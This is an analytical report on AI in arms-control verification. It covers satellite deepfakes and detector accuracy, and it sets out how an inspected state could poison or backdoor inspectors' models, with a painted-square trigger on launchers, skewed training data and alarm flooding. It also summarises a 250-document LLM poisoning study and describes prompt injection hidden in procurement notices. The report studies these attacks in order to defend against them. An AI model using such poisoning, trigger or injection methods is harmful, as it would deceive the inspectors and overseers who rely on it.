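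There is no public case of a deepfake deceiving the IAEA or any other treaty verifier. But The Decoder reports that AI-made images supplied through an Iranian agency network got past editors at Der Spiegel, Die Zeit and the Süddeutsche Zeitung and were published. The known cases are a biased sample because they include only the fakes that somebody caught, often thanks to a watermark or an obvious mistake.

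### How well detectors work

Tools that detect deepfakes of people can use facial cues, which satellite images lack. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) lists repeated textures and abrupt transitions as typical signs of an AI-made landscape. Detectors learn such signs from examples, so they may miss forgeries made with a generator they haven't seen.

Arndt and colleagues tested this with five detectors, all trained on the same GDD images. They then introduced fakes from unfamiliar generators, and after that, real images from unfamiliar sources as well:

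| Detector | Fakes caught, familiar generators | Fakes caught, unfamiliar generators | Real images accepted, familiar sources | Real images accepted, unfamiliar sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDE | 99% | 79% | 99% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 100% | 83% | 90% | 54% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 72% | 99% | 93% |
| SimLBR | 95% | 78% | 93% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 75% | 72% | 55% | 68% |

The four better detectors caught nearly every fake from a familiar generator but missed between 17% and 28% of fakes from unfamiliar ones. *SimLBR* (2026), which introduced one of these detectors, claims that its method generalises to any generator, but the table doesn't support a claim that strong.

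If one picture in ten is fake, and both the generators and the sources are unfamiliar, only about a third of the pictures AIDE flags would be fake. Out of 1,000 pictures, AIDE would flag 79 of the 100 fakes but also 162 of the 900 real ones.

The last column also matters for the liar's dividend, because a state that wanted to dismiss a genuine picture could run it through all five detectors and publish any verdict of "fake". Co-Spy alone rejected 46% of real images from unfamiliar sources. If the detectors made their mistakes independently, at least one would call a genuine picture fake about 78% of the time. They probably share some mistakes, so the true figure is likely lower, but it can't be below Co-Spy's 46%.

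Training on older collections leads to worse results. After training on RSFAKE-1M, a collection of a million images, the detector AIDE scored 98% on that collection but 68% on GDD, where guessing would score 50%. Arndt and colleagues also tested software that marks which pixels a forger has changed. One program scored 0.95 out of 1 on the collection it had trained on and 0.27 on their own collection, GDD. Training on GDD raised the second score to 0.80, but copied objects remained among the hardest changes to find.

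Social media sites usually compress the pictures people post, which adds another difficulty. JPEG compression discards fine texture, where many detectors look for traces of a generator. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) measured the effect on 800 real and 700 fake everyday photographs. Under fairly heavy compression, the chance that one version of a detector rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real photograph fell from 82.5% to 77.6%. For another version, it rose slightly, from 74.0% to 76.2%.

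*FAIR* (2026) describes a method that makes detectors rely less on fine texture. The method improved one detector's accuracy by 18.55% under very light compression, but made the same detector perform worse under heavy compression. These results come from everyday photographs and may not carry over to satellite images. A verifier can avoid the compression problem by getting the original file from the satellite company.

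A forger with a copy of the detector can also keep adjusting a fake until it passes, as with any other classifier. Detectors are therefore useful for deciding which pictures to check first, but a poor basis for accusing anyone.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A hidden watermark is better evidence that a picture is synthetic than a detector's guess. If a picture carries Google's SynthID watermark, Google's AI very probably made at least part of it. But a picture without the watermark may still come from another company's model, or from one that a state trained itself. The check can also fail on Google's own images. PetaPixel's *Google Earth Pulls AI Image Generator After Users Created Misleading Images* (2026) reports that the BBC tricked Gemini, Google's chatbot, into calling fake Google Earth images real.

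Provenance records instead document where genuine files come from. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or an editing program attaches a record of what made the file, when, and what was changed. It adds a hash of the picture and signs the whole record. Each later program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so a viewer can follow the file back to its origin. Jaclyn Kerr, a researcher at the US National Defense University, suggests that platforms could require verifiable signatures on everything people post (*Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment*).

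Provenance records are lost when someone takes a screenshot, and so many genuine files lack them that a missing record is hardly suspicious. A doctored picture can also carry a valid signature, as the one of Volkel would have if the company that sold it had signed it. Provenance would still have helped with the false MizarVision account, which could have copied MizarVision's logo but not its private key.

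For treaty verification, the record would ideally begin on the satellite or at the ground station, before anyone can edit the image. The inspected state could then also check that inspectors hadn't altered the image, which would make the image harder to dismiss.

### Shadows, orbits and a second satellite

Inspectors can also test a picture against the physical world. A building of height h casts a shadow on flat ground of length

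h / tan(e)

where e is the sun's angle above the horizon. If a building is 20 metres tall and the sun stood at 30° at the time in the caption, the shadow should be about 35 metres long. A 20-metre shadow would mean that the sun stood at 45°, so the time or the picture is wrong. At a resolution of 50 centimetres the difference is 30 pixels, which is easy to measure. All shadows should also point the same way, including those of any objects a forger has added.

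Anyone can also use public orbital data to calculate whether a particular satellite could have photographed the site at the stated time, and weather records show whether cloud would have blocked its view. *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026), advice from the map platform Soar Atlas, warns that fakes often contain more detail than most commercial satellites can record.

These checks catch careless forgers, but a forger could pass them by starting with a genuine picture, whose time, weather and background shadows are already right, and calculating the added object's shadow with the same formula.

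If someone publishes an image of a secret enrichment hall, inspectors can check it by ordering a new picture of the site from another company without announcing it. The new picture is much harder to fake, because a forger may have matched every existing picture of the site but can't add a hall to one that hasn't been taken yet. If the image shows launchers on a road and they have since left, a new picture won't help, so inspectors have to search other companies' archives for pictures taken the same day.

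Radar is a useful second source because it records different information. A real hall's walls and roof reflect the radar pulse, and the resulting image can reveal the hall's height. Software that converts images from one sensor type to another could help a forger make a matching radar image, but the forger would still have to get it into a radar company's archive. *Geo-DefakeHop* noted that checking images against other satellites would take government analysts too long. That is true for every picture on the internet, but time is much less of an obstacle when checking the few on which someone might base an accusation.

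### Arms-control disputes without deepfakes

States contested evidence about weapons treaties long before AI could generate images. Kerr describes how the Soviet Union disguised its biological weapons programme as civilian medical research, invented explanations for deadly outbreaks that followed accidents, and took international inspectors on staged tours.

In a study for CSIS, Joseph Rodgers examines three more recent Russian campaigns. One followed an attack in April 2018, when the Syrian military dropped gas cylinders on the town of Douma, killing between 40 and 70 people. Russian and Syrian officials and state media put out many contradictory accounts to deny the attack, and networks of bots and trolls spread them. In one week, six of the ten most-retweeted posts about Douma came from supporters of the Syrian government. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which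 checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, took almost a year to publish its final report, which found evidence of chlorine.

In the second campaign, Russia fabricated a violation. It claimed that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories, and China helped spread the claim. In 2022 Russia used a procedure of the Biological Weapons Convention to call a meeting about the claim. The meeting reached no formal conclusions.

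The third concerned the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States declared that Russia had broken it. Russia first denied that the missile in question existed, then admitted that it did but said its range was legal. It also accused the United States of violations. Washington gave no concrete public explanation until November 2018, because much of its evidence came from secret sources. For more than four years, Russia could point out that nobody had shown any proof.

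Rodgers argues that these campaigns eroded all three agreements, though he admits that their effects are hard to measure. The INF case supports his argument least. NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in material breach, so the denials failed to persuade the governments that mattered most. The United States then left the treaty because it believed its own evidence of a Russian violation.

### What synthetic media add

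Denial and fabrication already worked without AI, so synthetic media mainly make them easier and more specific. A false claim can now come with a picture of a particular building, and a state can produce hundreds of versions to see which one spreads.

This also weakens the defence that Rodgers found most effective. While the official investigation of Douma was still under way, Bellingcat used photographs and videos from social media to reconstruct the attack, estimate the number of victims and work out roughly where the cylinders had fallen. Such work is possible only if analysts can trust strangers' pictures after checking them. If most of the material is fake, each genuine item takes longer to find. A state that posted 200 fakes, each taking half an hour to check, would use up 100 hours of analysts' time.

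To illustrate the liar's dividend with numbers, suppose a newspaper reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has built a secret enrichment hall. If the hall exists, there is a 50% chance that a picture of it will surface. If it doesn't, there is a 1% chance that a convincing fake will surface. Seeing a picture then raises the reader's estimate to about 85%. If AI makes the fake ten times as likely, the same picture raises the estimate to only about 36%, even if the picture is genuine. An inspector who ordered the image directly from the satellite company can be as confident as before.

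So far this is mostly a prediction. FAS and Jake Godin, a Bellingcat researcher quoted by NPR, both expect governments to dismiss real satellite images as fake more often, and PolitiFact already warns its readers about false claims that a picture is AI-made. None of them gives an example from a nuclear treaty dispute. If the prediction is right, inspectors will find it harder to convince others of what they know.

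Rodgers recommends declassifying evidence faster, which would have shortened the four years of argument over the INF Treaty. He also suggests that future treaties should have a commission for complaints about disinformation, and that making claims about the treaty outside the commission could count as a violation. That might silence an honest accuser as easily as a liar. A better rule would require any government that publishes a satellite image as evidence to name the satellite, the time and the coordinates, so that others can order their own pictures of the same place. Governments would have to use commercial images, not those from their own secret satellites.

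## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means altering the data used to train a model so that the finished model makes errors that suit the attacker. A forged satellite picture can therefore do damage even if no government ever sees it, because it may end up in the training data for an inspector's model. One possible result is a backdoor, which makes the model give the wrong answer when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in the input, but work normally otherwise. Poisoning creates a weakness during training, perhaps years before the state breaks any rule, whereas an evasion attack has to find one in a finished model.

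### Few examples and many suppliers

Developers can train image classifiers on ImageNet, a public collection of more than 14 million pictures, but nobody has a comparable collection of pictures of secret enrichment halls. Gastelum and colleagues give several reasons besides the IAEA's confidentiality why safeguards images are scarce. Some would reveal commercial or security secrets, and others have been lost because files were damaged or their formats became obsolete. Some never existed, because a state might choose a workable technology that hardly anyone has built. Even expert labels contain errors and disagreements, according to *A Large Safeguards-informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset For Computer Vision Research And Development*.

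Much of what inspectors do have shows sites that the inspected state controls, and the state's declarations often supply the labels.

Simulation can fill some of the gaps. *Synthetic Data Generation For Inference In Remote Sensing Of Nuclear Non-proliferation Activities* (Burke, Chin and colleagues, 2020) describes artificial data on nuclear facilities, created because real data were hard to collect. IQT Labs, part of an investment fund for American intelligence agencies, built RarePlanes, which combines real and artificial satellite images. The inspected state has less influence over simulated data, but outside suppliers may have some. Sandia, for example, bought the digital models of gas bottles and an oil refinery for its Limbo images from an online marketplace.

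Developers also rarely train a model from scratch. Sandia took networks that others had trained on everyday pictures and trained them further on Limbo, a step called fine-tuning. Large language models learn first from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could therefore poison a model before the inspectors' own developers start work on it.

### Wrong lessons without an attacker

Models also learn from misleading details that nobody planted. In *But it Looks so Real!*, Gastelum, Shead and Marshall trained classifiers on artificial pictures of remote manipulators, the mechanical arms used to handle radioactive material. Software placed each arm in front of a randomly chosen industrial scene, so the background gave no clue to whether a picture contained an arm. Accuracy on real photographs still fell when the researchers replaced panoramic backgrounds with ordinary ones, and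 fell further with plain colours or random texture.

Their models for uranium cylinders made cruder mistakes. Classifiers trained only on images of uranium cylinders and empty backgrounds responded to anything cylindrical. Object detectors often marked people as cylinders because the artificial images contained no people. When real cylinders stood in a row, the models based their output on only the first few.

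Sandia responded by adding barrels, rows of cylinders and eventually artificial people to the training pictures. But as Gastelum and colleagues point out, nobody can supply an example of every object a model might confuse with a cylinder. The gap between artificial and real pictures was still a problem in 2024, when Shead looked for ways to narrow it in *Reducing the Feature Distance between Real and Synthetic Data*.

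These errors all occur because training rewards a model for using any detail that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the object. In a well-known case that Gastelum and colleagues cite, a model mistook dogs for wolves when there was snow in the background. A state that controls what is in front of the camera can deliberately plant such a misleading detail.

### A white square on empty launchers

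Suppose a treaty limits the number of mobile launchers that carry a missile but allows any number of empty ones. The inspecting state trains a model to distinguish loaded launchers from empty ones in satellite images. For years, the host paints a white square on the roof of every launcher it declares empty and says the square is a maintenance mark. The launchers are empty, as any visiting inspector can confirm. Then the host loads missiles onto some of them and leaves the squares on.

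A simple model that treats each clue as independent shows what happens. In the training pictures, the outline of a missile canister is visible on 90% of loaded launchers, and shadows produce a similar outline on 10% of empty ones. Seeing the outline therefore multiplies the odds of "loaded" by 9. The software finds a white square on 99% of empty launchers and, because of glare, on 1% of loaded ones, so a square divides the odds of "loaded" by 99. If a loaded launcher with a square appears and the model starts from even odds, it calculates

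odds of "loaded" = 9 × 1/99 = 1/11

The model puts the probability that a canister is present at about 8%, so it reports "empty" although the canister is in plain view. A model trained before the host began painting would have put it at 90%.

The host doesn't have to paint the square on every empty launcher. If it paints one in ten, the square appears on about 11% of empty launchers but only 1% of loaded ones. The model then gives a marked, loaded launcher a 45% chance of being loaded, so it still reports "empty". The attack works because the square almost never appears on a loaded launcher in the training pictures. Adding a million pictures of ships and lorries would not change that. Neural networks combine clues in more complicated ways, but Sandia's results suggest that they are at least as prone to relying on the wrong ones.

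### Wrong labels, chosen examples and a moving baseline

In this example every label is correct. The host could instead falsify the labels by declaring loaded launchers empty. If a fifth of the pictures labelled "empty" show loaded launchers, the canister outline appears in 26% of them, up from 10%, and seeing the outline multiplies the odds of "loaded" by only about 3.5. This makes the model worse at recognising every loaded launcher, marked or not. But a false declaration already violates the treaty, and one visit to a falsely declared launcher would expose it.

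Without lying or painting anything, a host could also teach the model to associate concrete with "empty" by parking empty launchers on concrete and loaded ones under trees whenever a satellite passes. Sample and Eggers (2020) warn in *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, that attackers can corrupt a model merely by manipulating the quantities and groupings of clean data. Inspectors would find it hard to object, since bases have many innocent reasons for parking vehicles in a particular place.

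If a model keeps learning from recent activity, a host can gradually change what it treats as normal. Suppose software raises an alarm when a month's truck traffic at a bunker is more than 25% above the average of the previous 12 months. A host that increased traffic by 3% a month would double it in two years without raising an alarm, because no month would be more than about 21% above that average. If the software compared each month with a fixed reference year instead, it would raise an alarm in the eighth month.

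### Backdoors in object detectors

Most research on image backdoors concerns classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. Software that counts launchers needs a detector, which locates each object, and attacks on detectors are newer. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes attacks that make objects disappear from a detector's output. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports that earlier researchers used a T-shirt as a physical trigger, and that others used correctly labelled training data to make objects disappear. *DETOUR* (2026) describes an attack in which a single trigger anywhere in the picture could make the detector either miss an object or mislabel it.

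A T-shirt close to a camera fills far more of the picture than a mark on a launcher would in a satellite image, so these results don't show that a painted trigger would work from orbit. A simple painted shape could still be visible, though. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, a white square 1.5 metres across covers 25 pixels. The computed patches used in evasion attacks failed at a distance because the camera could not resolve their fine patterns, but a trigger can be a plain shape because the model has learned to react to it. Paint may therefore be more useful for poisoning a satellite model than for evading one.

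*FIGhost* (2025), a study of traffic signs, points out that physical triggers affect every target once in place, and that someone has to remove them by hand, which may expose the attacker. A host can reduce that risk by repainting launchers in its own garage. But if inspectors ever find a missile in a launcher marked with a white square, they have a reason to re-examine every old picture that shows the mark.

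### The 250-document experiment

The largest published experiment of this kind concerns language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training text or only a fixed number of documents. The researchers worked at institutions including the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

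The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, a trigger phrase and a run of random words. They then compared what the models wrote with and without the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 indicated visibly damaged text, and the trigger caused rises of over 200.

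The trigger made the models write gibberish, but it did not make them leak secrets or give plausible false answers. Without it, they wrote normally. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

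Gibberish would draw an inspector's attention to the document a cheating state was trying to hide. Two smaller experiments tested triggers closer to what such a state would want. In one, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In the other, researchers fine-tuned finished assistants so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. In both, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For one assistant, this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. If image models behave the same way, inspectors can't dilute the poison in a host's pictures by adding clean pictures from elsewhere.

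Anthropic nevertheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This argument is weaker for treaty verification, because an agency that buys a commercial language model usually can't inspect its training text, and an agency that inspects the launcher pictures will find only genuine images with correct labels. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it harder to get their text into a training set than to write enough of it, but this hardly applies to a state whose own bases appear in the pictures.

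### Text planted for open-source tools

A state could try the same attack on the IAEA's prototype for ranking documents as on the launcher model. Suppose a state-run institute ends hundreds of dull papers with the same funding acknowledgement. Analysts correctly tag the papers as irrelevant, and a model trained on these tags learns to treat the acknowledgement as a sign of irrelevance. The institute then adds the acknowledgement to its one paper on centrifuge work. There is no known case of this, and a state that wanted to keep the work secret would normally not publish at all. The method makes more sense for documents that have to be public, such as tenders and customs records.

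A state could also poison the general text that a language model first learns from. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. This would be a slow and uncertain way to attack a particular agency, because the state can't know which model the agency will use.

Prompt injection requires no influence over training. An attacker puts instructions into a document, hoping that a language model will follow them when it reads the document. A procurement notice could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to classify the notice as agricultural. An analyst who opened the page would see nothing unusual, and may never open it if the software ranks it last. The attack is possible because the model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them. Letting the model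 answer from the agency's own library, as Parada and colleagues favour, doesn't help if the library contains planted documents. Anthropic describes a related attack in which someone plants a backdoor during training and later puts the trigger on a website, so that models fail when they retrieve the page.

Software can remove invisible text before the model reads a page, but this doesn't stop instructions in ordinary print. Developers can prevent the model from sending messages or deleting files, which limits the damage in an office. But for inspectors the main danger is a wrong relevance score, and the model has to give scores to be useful. A more promising check is a second ranking that only counts technical terms, because a program that counts words can't follow instructions in the text. If one ranking puts a document near the top and the other near the bottom, an analyst reads it. A state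 can defeat this check by avoiding technical terms, although that is difficult in a tender for specialised equipment.

Analysts can also read a random sample of low-ranked documents. This works less well than sampling satellite pictures, because a launcher may appear in dozens of pictures, while the crucial evidence may be in a single document. Analysts who read 5% of the low-ranked documents would then have a 5% chance of finding it.

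### The Idaho studies

Idaho National Laboratory has examined attacks on AI in nuclear settings more broadly. *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, 2020) illustrates a backdoor with a face-recognition system at a plant gate that normally works well but mistakes someone with a small sticker on their face for an employee. Eggers and Sample also warn that poisoned or otherwise corrupted accounting software could fail to detect missing nuclear material.

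They found no study that ranked the risk of attacks on AI, and judged such attacks possible but much less likely than simpler cyber or physical ones. They expected attacks on AI to become more frequent within three to ten years of late 2023. The companion report by Sample and Eggers lists 19 ways in which AI can fail and rates none of them as a greater concern than ordinary hacking. But it adds that poisoning attracts attackers partly because a poisoned model can't recover quickly.

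*Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project in which teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University received attack scenarios, including poisoning and backdoors. Each team subverted a model intended for the automatic control of advanced reactors, in some cases making it misclassify changes in a reactor's state.

All three studies are about protecting plants from saboteurs, thieves and disloyal employees, who first have to get access to the data. An inspected state already has access to much of the data that inspectors use, and can change what appears in satellite images without breaking into anything. The Idaho researchers' 2020 rating of these attacks as unlikely is therefore weak evidence of how likely an inspected state is to try one.

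### Provenance and reference pictures

Inspectors can record where each training picture and label came from, so that they can remove everything a suspect source supplied and retrain the model. These records don't protect against the white square, because the inspectors' own satellite took the pictures and the scene was real. Sample and Eggers make a similar point about information security in general, which can establish who entered data but not whether the data are true. The records are more useful for labels. If they show whether "empty" rests on a visit or only on the host's declaration, developers can give the declared cases less weight.

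Inspectors can also use reference pictures that the host doesn't control, such as images of their own country's launchers or computer-generated ones. These may look too different from the host's vehicles, as Sandia found with artificial cylinders. Editing the existing pictures takes less work, but the developers have to know which detail to add. If they paste the white square onto half of the loaded launchers in the training set, the square loses most of its value as a clue, and the simple model gives a marked, loaded launcher an 82% chance of being loaded.

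### Held-out bases and second models

Developers can check whether a model relies on local quirks by training it on some bases and testing it on others. If the host has painted a square on every empty launcher at the training bases and on none at the test base, the model will report nearly all the empty launchers at the test base as loaded, because the absence of a square counts as strong evidence of a missile.

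A host that paints the square on only one empty launcher in ten would pass this test. Most empty launchers then have no square, so the model still classifies unmarked launchers correctly by their outline. The test cannot reveal the backdoor because no real picture yet shows a marked launcher carrying a missile, which is the combination that fools the model.

Inspectors can train a second model on different data and have a person check every picture on which the two disagree. This helps if one model was trained without pictures of the host's launchers, but it fails if both were trained on pictures of the same bases. Two language models trained on the public web may well have been trained on the same 250 poisoned documents. Splitting a small dataset also leaves each model with too few examples, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tried this against evasion attacks.

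### Searching for the trigger

Developers can cover one part of a picture at a time and watch how the verdict changes. If covering the white square on an empty launcher flips the verdict to "loaded", the model is relying on the square. When the host has painted only one launcher in ten, the same test raises the estimated chance of "loaded" from about 1% to 11%. The verdict doesn't flip, so someone has to notice the change in probability. Sandia found that its models were reacting to the wrong objects by using related methods, which highlight the pixels that influence a verdict. The methods sometimes gave different explanations, so Gastelum and colleagues compared three of them.

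Software can also search for a small pattern that makes a network label almost every "loaded" picture "empty". The search produces false alarms, because ordinary networks have weaknesses that nobody planted. It can also miss triggers made of more than one object. *CIS-BA* cites attacks that use combinations of objects, and a host could similarly use a launcher parked between two fuel trucks as a trigger.

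There are far too many possible text triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10¹⁵ sequences of three. Trying phrases close to the trigger may not help either, because models in the smaller experiments by Souly and colleagues behaved normally when given a phrase that only resembled it. Filtering suspicious examples out of the training text is not a complete defence, since the same researchers cite an attack that taught a model a response that never appeared in the training text.

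### Rules for retraining

Inspectors can also control when a model learns from new data. They can keep a fixed reference period, require a person to approve each change to it, and run old versions of the model alongside the new one. A slow increase in traffic then appears as a growing difference between the versions' outputs. These controls also produce more false alarms, because plants and bases change for legitimate reasons. After enough false alarms, the person who approves the changes may stop looking closely, or the host may supply a convincing explanation for each one.

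Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In the language-switching experiment by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor weakened gradually, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. But the new data must be clean. If new pictures of the base still show white squares only on empty launchers, retraining strengthens the model's association between the two.

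A treaty could prevent the host from teaching the model to link a launcher's markings with the label "empty". Morić and Korda propose that hosts paint codes on bombers for satellites to read, and launchers could carry codes too. If the inspecting state assigns the codes at random, the host can't use them to mark empty launchers. The host could still use another detail as a trigger, such as a tarpaulin or a parking place, so inspectors would also need to look inside some launchers that the software reports as empty. If ten out of 100 such launchers carry missiles, examining ten at random gives a 67% chance of finding at least one that is loaded, whatever the model has learned.

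## Whether AI makes a violation easier to hide

Inspectors can look inside ten launchers chosen at random, and this check works even if their AI model has been poisoned. But they can't look inside every launcher or open every picture, so for much of the evidence they have to decide how far to rely on a model that the inspected state may be trying to fool. Researchers disagree about whether technology will favour the inspectors or the cheats.

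### The pessimist's argument

The case for pessimism has four steps:

1. Data have outgrown the people who analyse them, so AI increasingly decides which evidence those people see.
2. A determined opponent can fool AI.
3. The inspected state has the motive and the means to do so.
4. AI therefore opens a new way to cheat.

The premises come from different researchers. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*, write that safeguards data are growing too fast for analysts and inspectors to review everything relevant without algorithms. Carlini and Wagner, among many others, have fooled models in experiments. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* covers the inspected state's influence over the data. Schanfein and Rynes, who worry about manipulated data from AI systems, come close to the conclusion.

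The premises are sound, but they show only that AI has a weakness. To conclude that AI makes a violation easier to hide, the pessimist also has to show that inspectors with AI give up some check that would have caught the violation.

### The reply

Optimists answer that a violation worth committing is large, lasts for years, and leaves traces in several monitoring channels. To hide it, the state has to defeat the monitoring in every channel for all that time. AI also examines data that nobody would otherwise look at.

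Morić and Korda write that large-scale silo construction is now nearly impossible to conceal, and that satellite monitoring would make deception increasingly difficult. They point out that no arms control regime has ever been completely safe against cheating, and their proposed regime aims to detect a significant build-up rather than every violation.

New Paradigms Forum's *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena* suggests that AI trained on large numbers of scientific papers might notice unusual changes in who works together on sensitive technologies, or which scientists have stopped publishing for no apparent reason. An analyst who reads papers one at a time is unlikely to notice these changes. To defeat such a search, a state would have to keep its weapons scientists publishing believable work on something else. This is a forecast, however, and many scientists stop publishing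 because they retire or change jobs.

The reply is strongest for objects like missile silos. War on the Rocks cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast silos, which are large and stay in one place, with biological weapons. The reply is weaker for anything a state can change without construction. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, points out that a software update can alter a military system without visibly changing its hardware. Satellites, with or without AI, would be little help in verifying a treaty that limited such software.

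### Whether violations will stay large

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, challenge the assumption that a nuclear programme has to be large. They expect AI to help states design weapons, plan centrifuge plants and manufacture parts with fewer specialists and foreign suppliers, which would leave less to detect. This concerns them more than the possibility that a state will fool image classifiers. A state can already assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, so monitoring has long concentrated on the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

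They describe the contest with two indices, one for the ability to conceal a programme and one for the ability to detect it. Concealment starts at 20 and follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Detection starts at 50 and rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve monitoring only after a crisis. If G is concealment minus detection, the chance of detecting a secret programme is

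0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 · G))

The 0.10 means that detection never falls below 10%, however good concealment becomes. Allison and Herzog assume that some state starts a secret weapons programme with a probability of 5% a year, and calculate how many programmes would go undetected in ten years. They compare the usual pace of improvement in detection with a "moonshot", in which governments make three much larger upgrades, starting in the first year:

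| Early doubling time of concealment | Usual upgrades | Moonshot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| About 2 years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Early investment removes nearly all the risk if growth is slowest, but almost none if it is fastest. The risk is much higher if states also become more willing to attempt a programme when they expect to escape detection. In the fastest case, the expected number of undetected programmes then rises to 1.44, or 0.90 with the moonshot. Allison and Herzog conclude that in such a world, governments would gain more from controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

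Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and its results depend heavily on the formula. When G rises from −10 to +10, the chance of detection falls from 98% to 12%. In the slowest scenario this takes about three and a half years, and there is no historical evidence that detection would collapse so abruptly. They check their assumed rate of attempts against the secret programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody found. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their formula the risk would fall by only about 6%.

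Allison and Herzog's distinction between knowledge and material is the more useful part of their argument. AI can replace some of the experts who know how to build a centrifuge, but the state still has to obtain uranium and run many centrifuges for months. Allison and Herzog accept that physics and the supply of material impose hard limits. Secret programmes may therefore become smaller, especially in staff and foreign purchases, but not invisible. Inspectors would then have fewer traces to work with, so losing one source of evidence because a model was fooled would matter more.

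### Channels that fail together

Suppose a hidden launcher could show up in optical satellite images, in radar images and on a gate camera, and each channel has a 60% chance of revealing it. If the channels are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

This calculation explains the optimists' confidence, since the state has to escape detection three times. But if one model reads both kinds of satellite image and the state has learned to fool it, only the camera still works as a check, and the chance of detection falls to 60%.

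Inspectors usually won't know whether the state has fooled the model. If they think there is a 50% chance that it has, their overall chance of detection is the average of 94% and 60%, or 77%. Two independent channels would give them 84%, so the gain from a third channel can be smaller than the loss from using a shared model.

Channels can also share a weakness if their models were trained on the same images, their data pass through the same server, or the same analyst reviews their alarms. Inspectors should therefore judge security by how many separate deceptions the state would have to carry out, rather than by the number of sensors.

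This complicates the IAEA workshop's recommendation to combine data from several sources for a more complete analysis. Combining them can reveal a contradiction that no single source shows, such as a truck that appears on radar but not in a photograph. But if a single model combines everything and outputs one score, the state needs to fool only that model. Inspectors can avoid this by recording a separate verdict for each source before combining them, and by keeping at least one source that involves no trained model, such as a seal or a simple radiation alarm.

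### A million images and 2,000 checks

Even if a model detects every violation, a state can hide one by causing so many false alarms that nobody has time to check the true ones. If inspectors collect a million satellite images a year and the model has a false alarm rate of 2%, it will raise about 20,000 false alarms. Staff who can check 2,000 images a year will see one alarm in ten.

Even so, the staff may be much better off than without AI. Suppose 20 of the million images show a violation. The table gives the chance that the staff open at least one of them:

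| How the staff use their 2,000 checks | Model flags 16 of the 20 | Model flags none of the 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on random images, ignoring the model | 4% | 4% |
| All on alarms | 81% | 0% |
| Half on alarms, half on images the model dismissed | 56% | 2% |

Inspectors who look at random have a 4% chance of detecting a violation. If the model works, it raises that chance to 81%, even though they read only 10% of its alarms. If the state fools it completely, the chance falls to zero. The inspectors are better off using the model unless they expect the state to fool it more than about 95% of the time.

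AI can make a violation easier to hide when it replaces people who could examine everything themselves. Suppose the cameras at a storage hall take 10,000 pictures between visits, and a reviewer used to look at all of them. If a model now selects 200 and nobody looks at the rest, a state that fools the model can hide something the reviewer would probably have noticed. AI makes cheating harder where it reads satellite images and documents that nobody had time for, but the pessimists have the stronger argument about video review, the best-developed use of AI in safeguards.

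The host can weaken any of these systems by flooding it with false alarms. If the host doubles the false alarm rate on the million images to 4%, for example by filling its bases with harmless vehicles that resemble launchers, the staff open only one alarm in 20. Their chance of opening a picture of the violation falls from 81% to 56%.

Inspectors can limit the damage by grouping alarms with the same apparent cause. If 3,000 alarms come from one crane, a person can check a few of them and clear the rest. The host may exploit this by moving a cask with the same crane, so the person should check a new random selection each time. Inspectors can also reserve some of their time for each site, so that a flood of alarms at one base doesn't use up the hours meant for the others. A sudden rise in false alarms at a site could also be a reason to visit.

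### Checking what the model dismissed

If people look at a random sample of the images that the model dismissed, the state can't rely on fooling the model alone. Suppose they open 10% of the dismissed images. If 20 of those images show the violation, the chance of opening at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

With only five such images, it is 41%. The audit therefore works better against violations that last. A state that parks extra launchers at a base for a year will appear in many pictures, but a state that moves a cask in an hour may appear in only a few.

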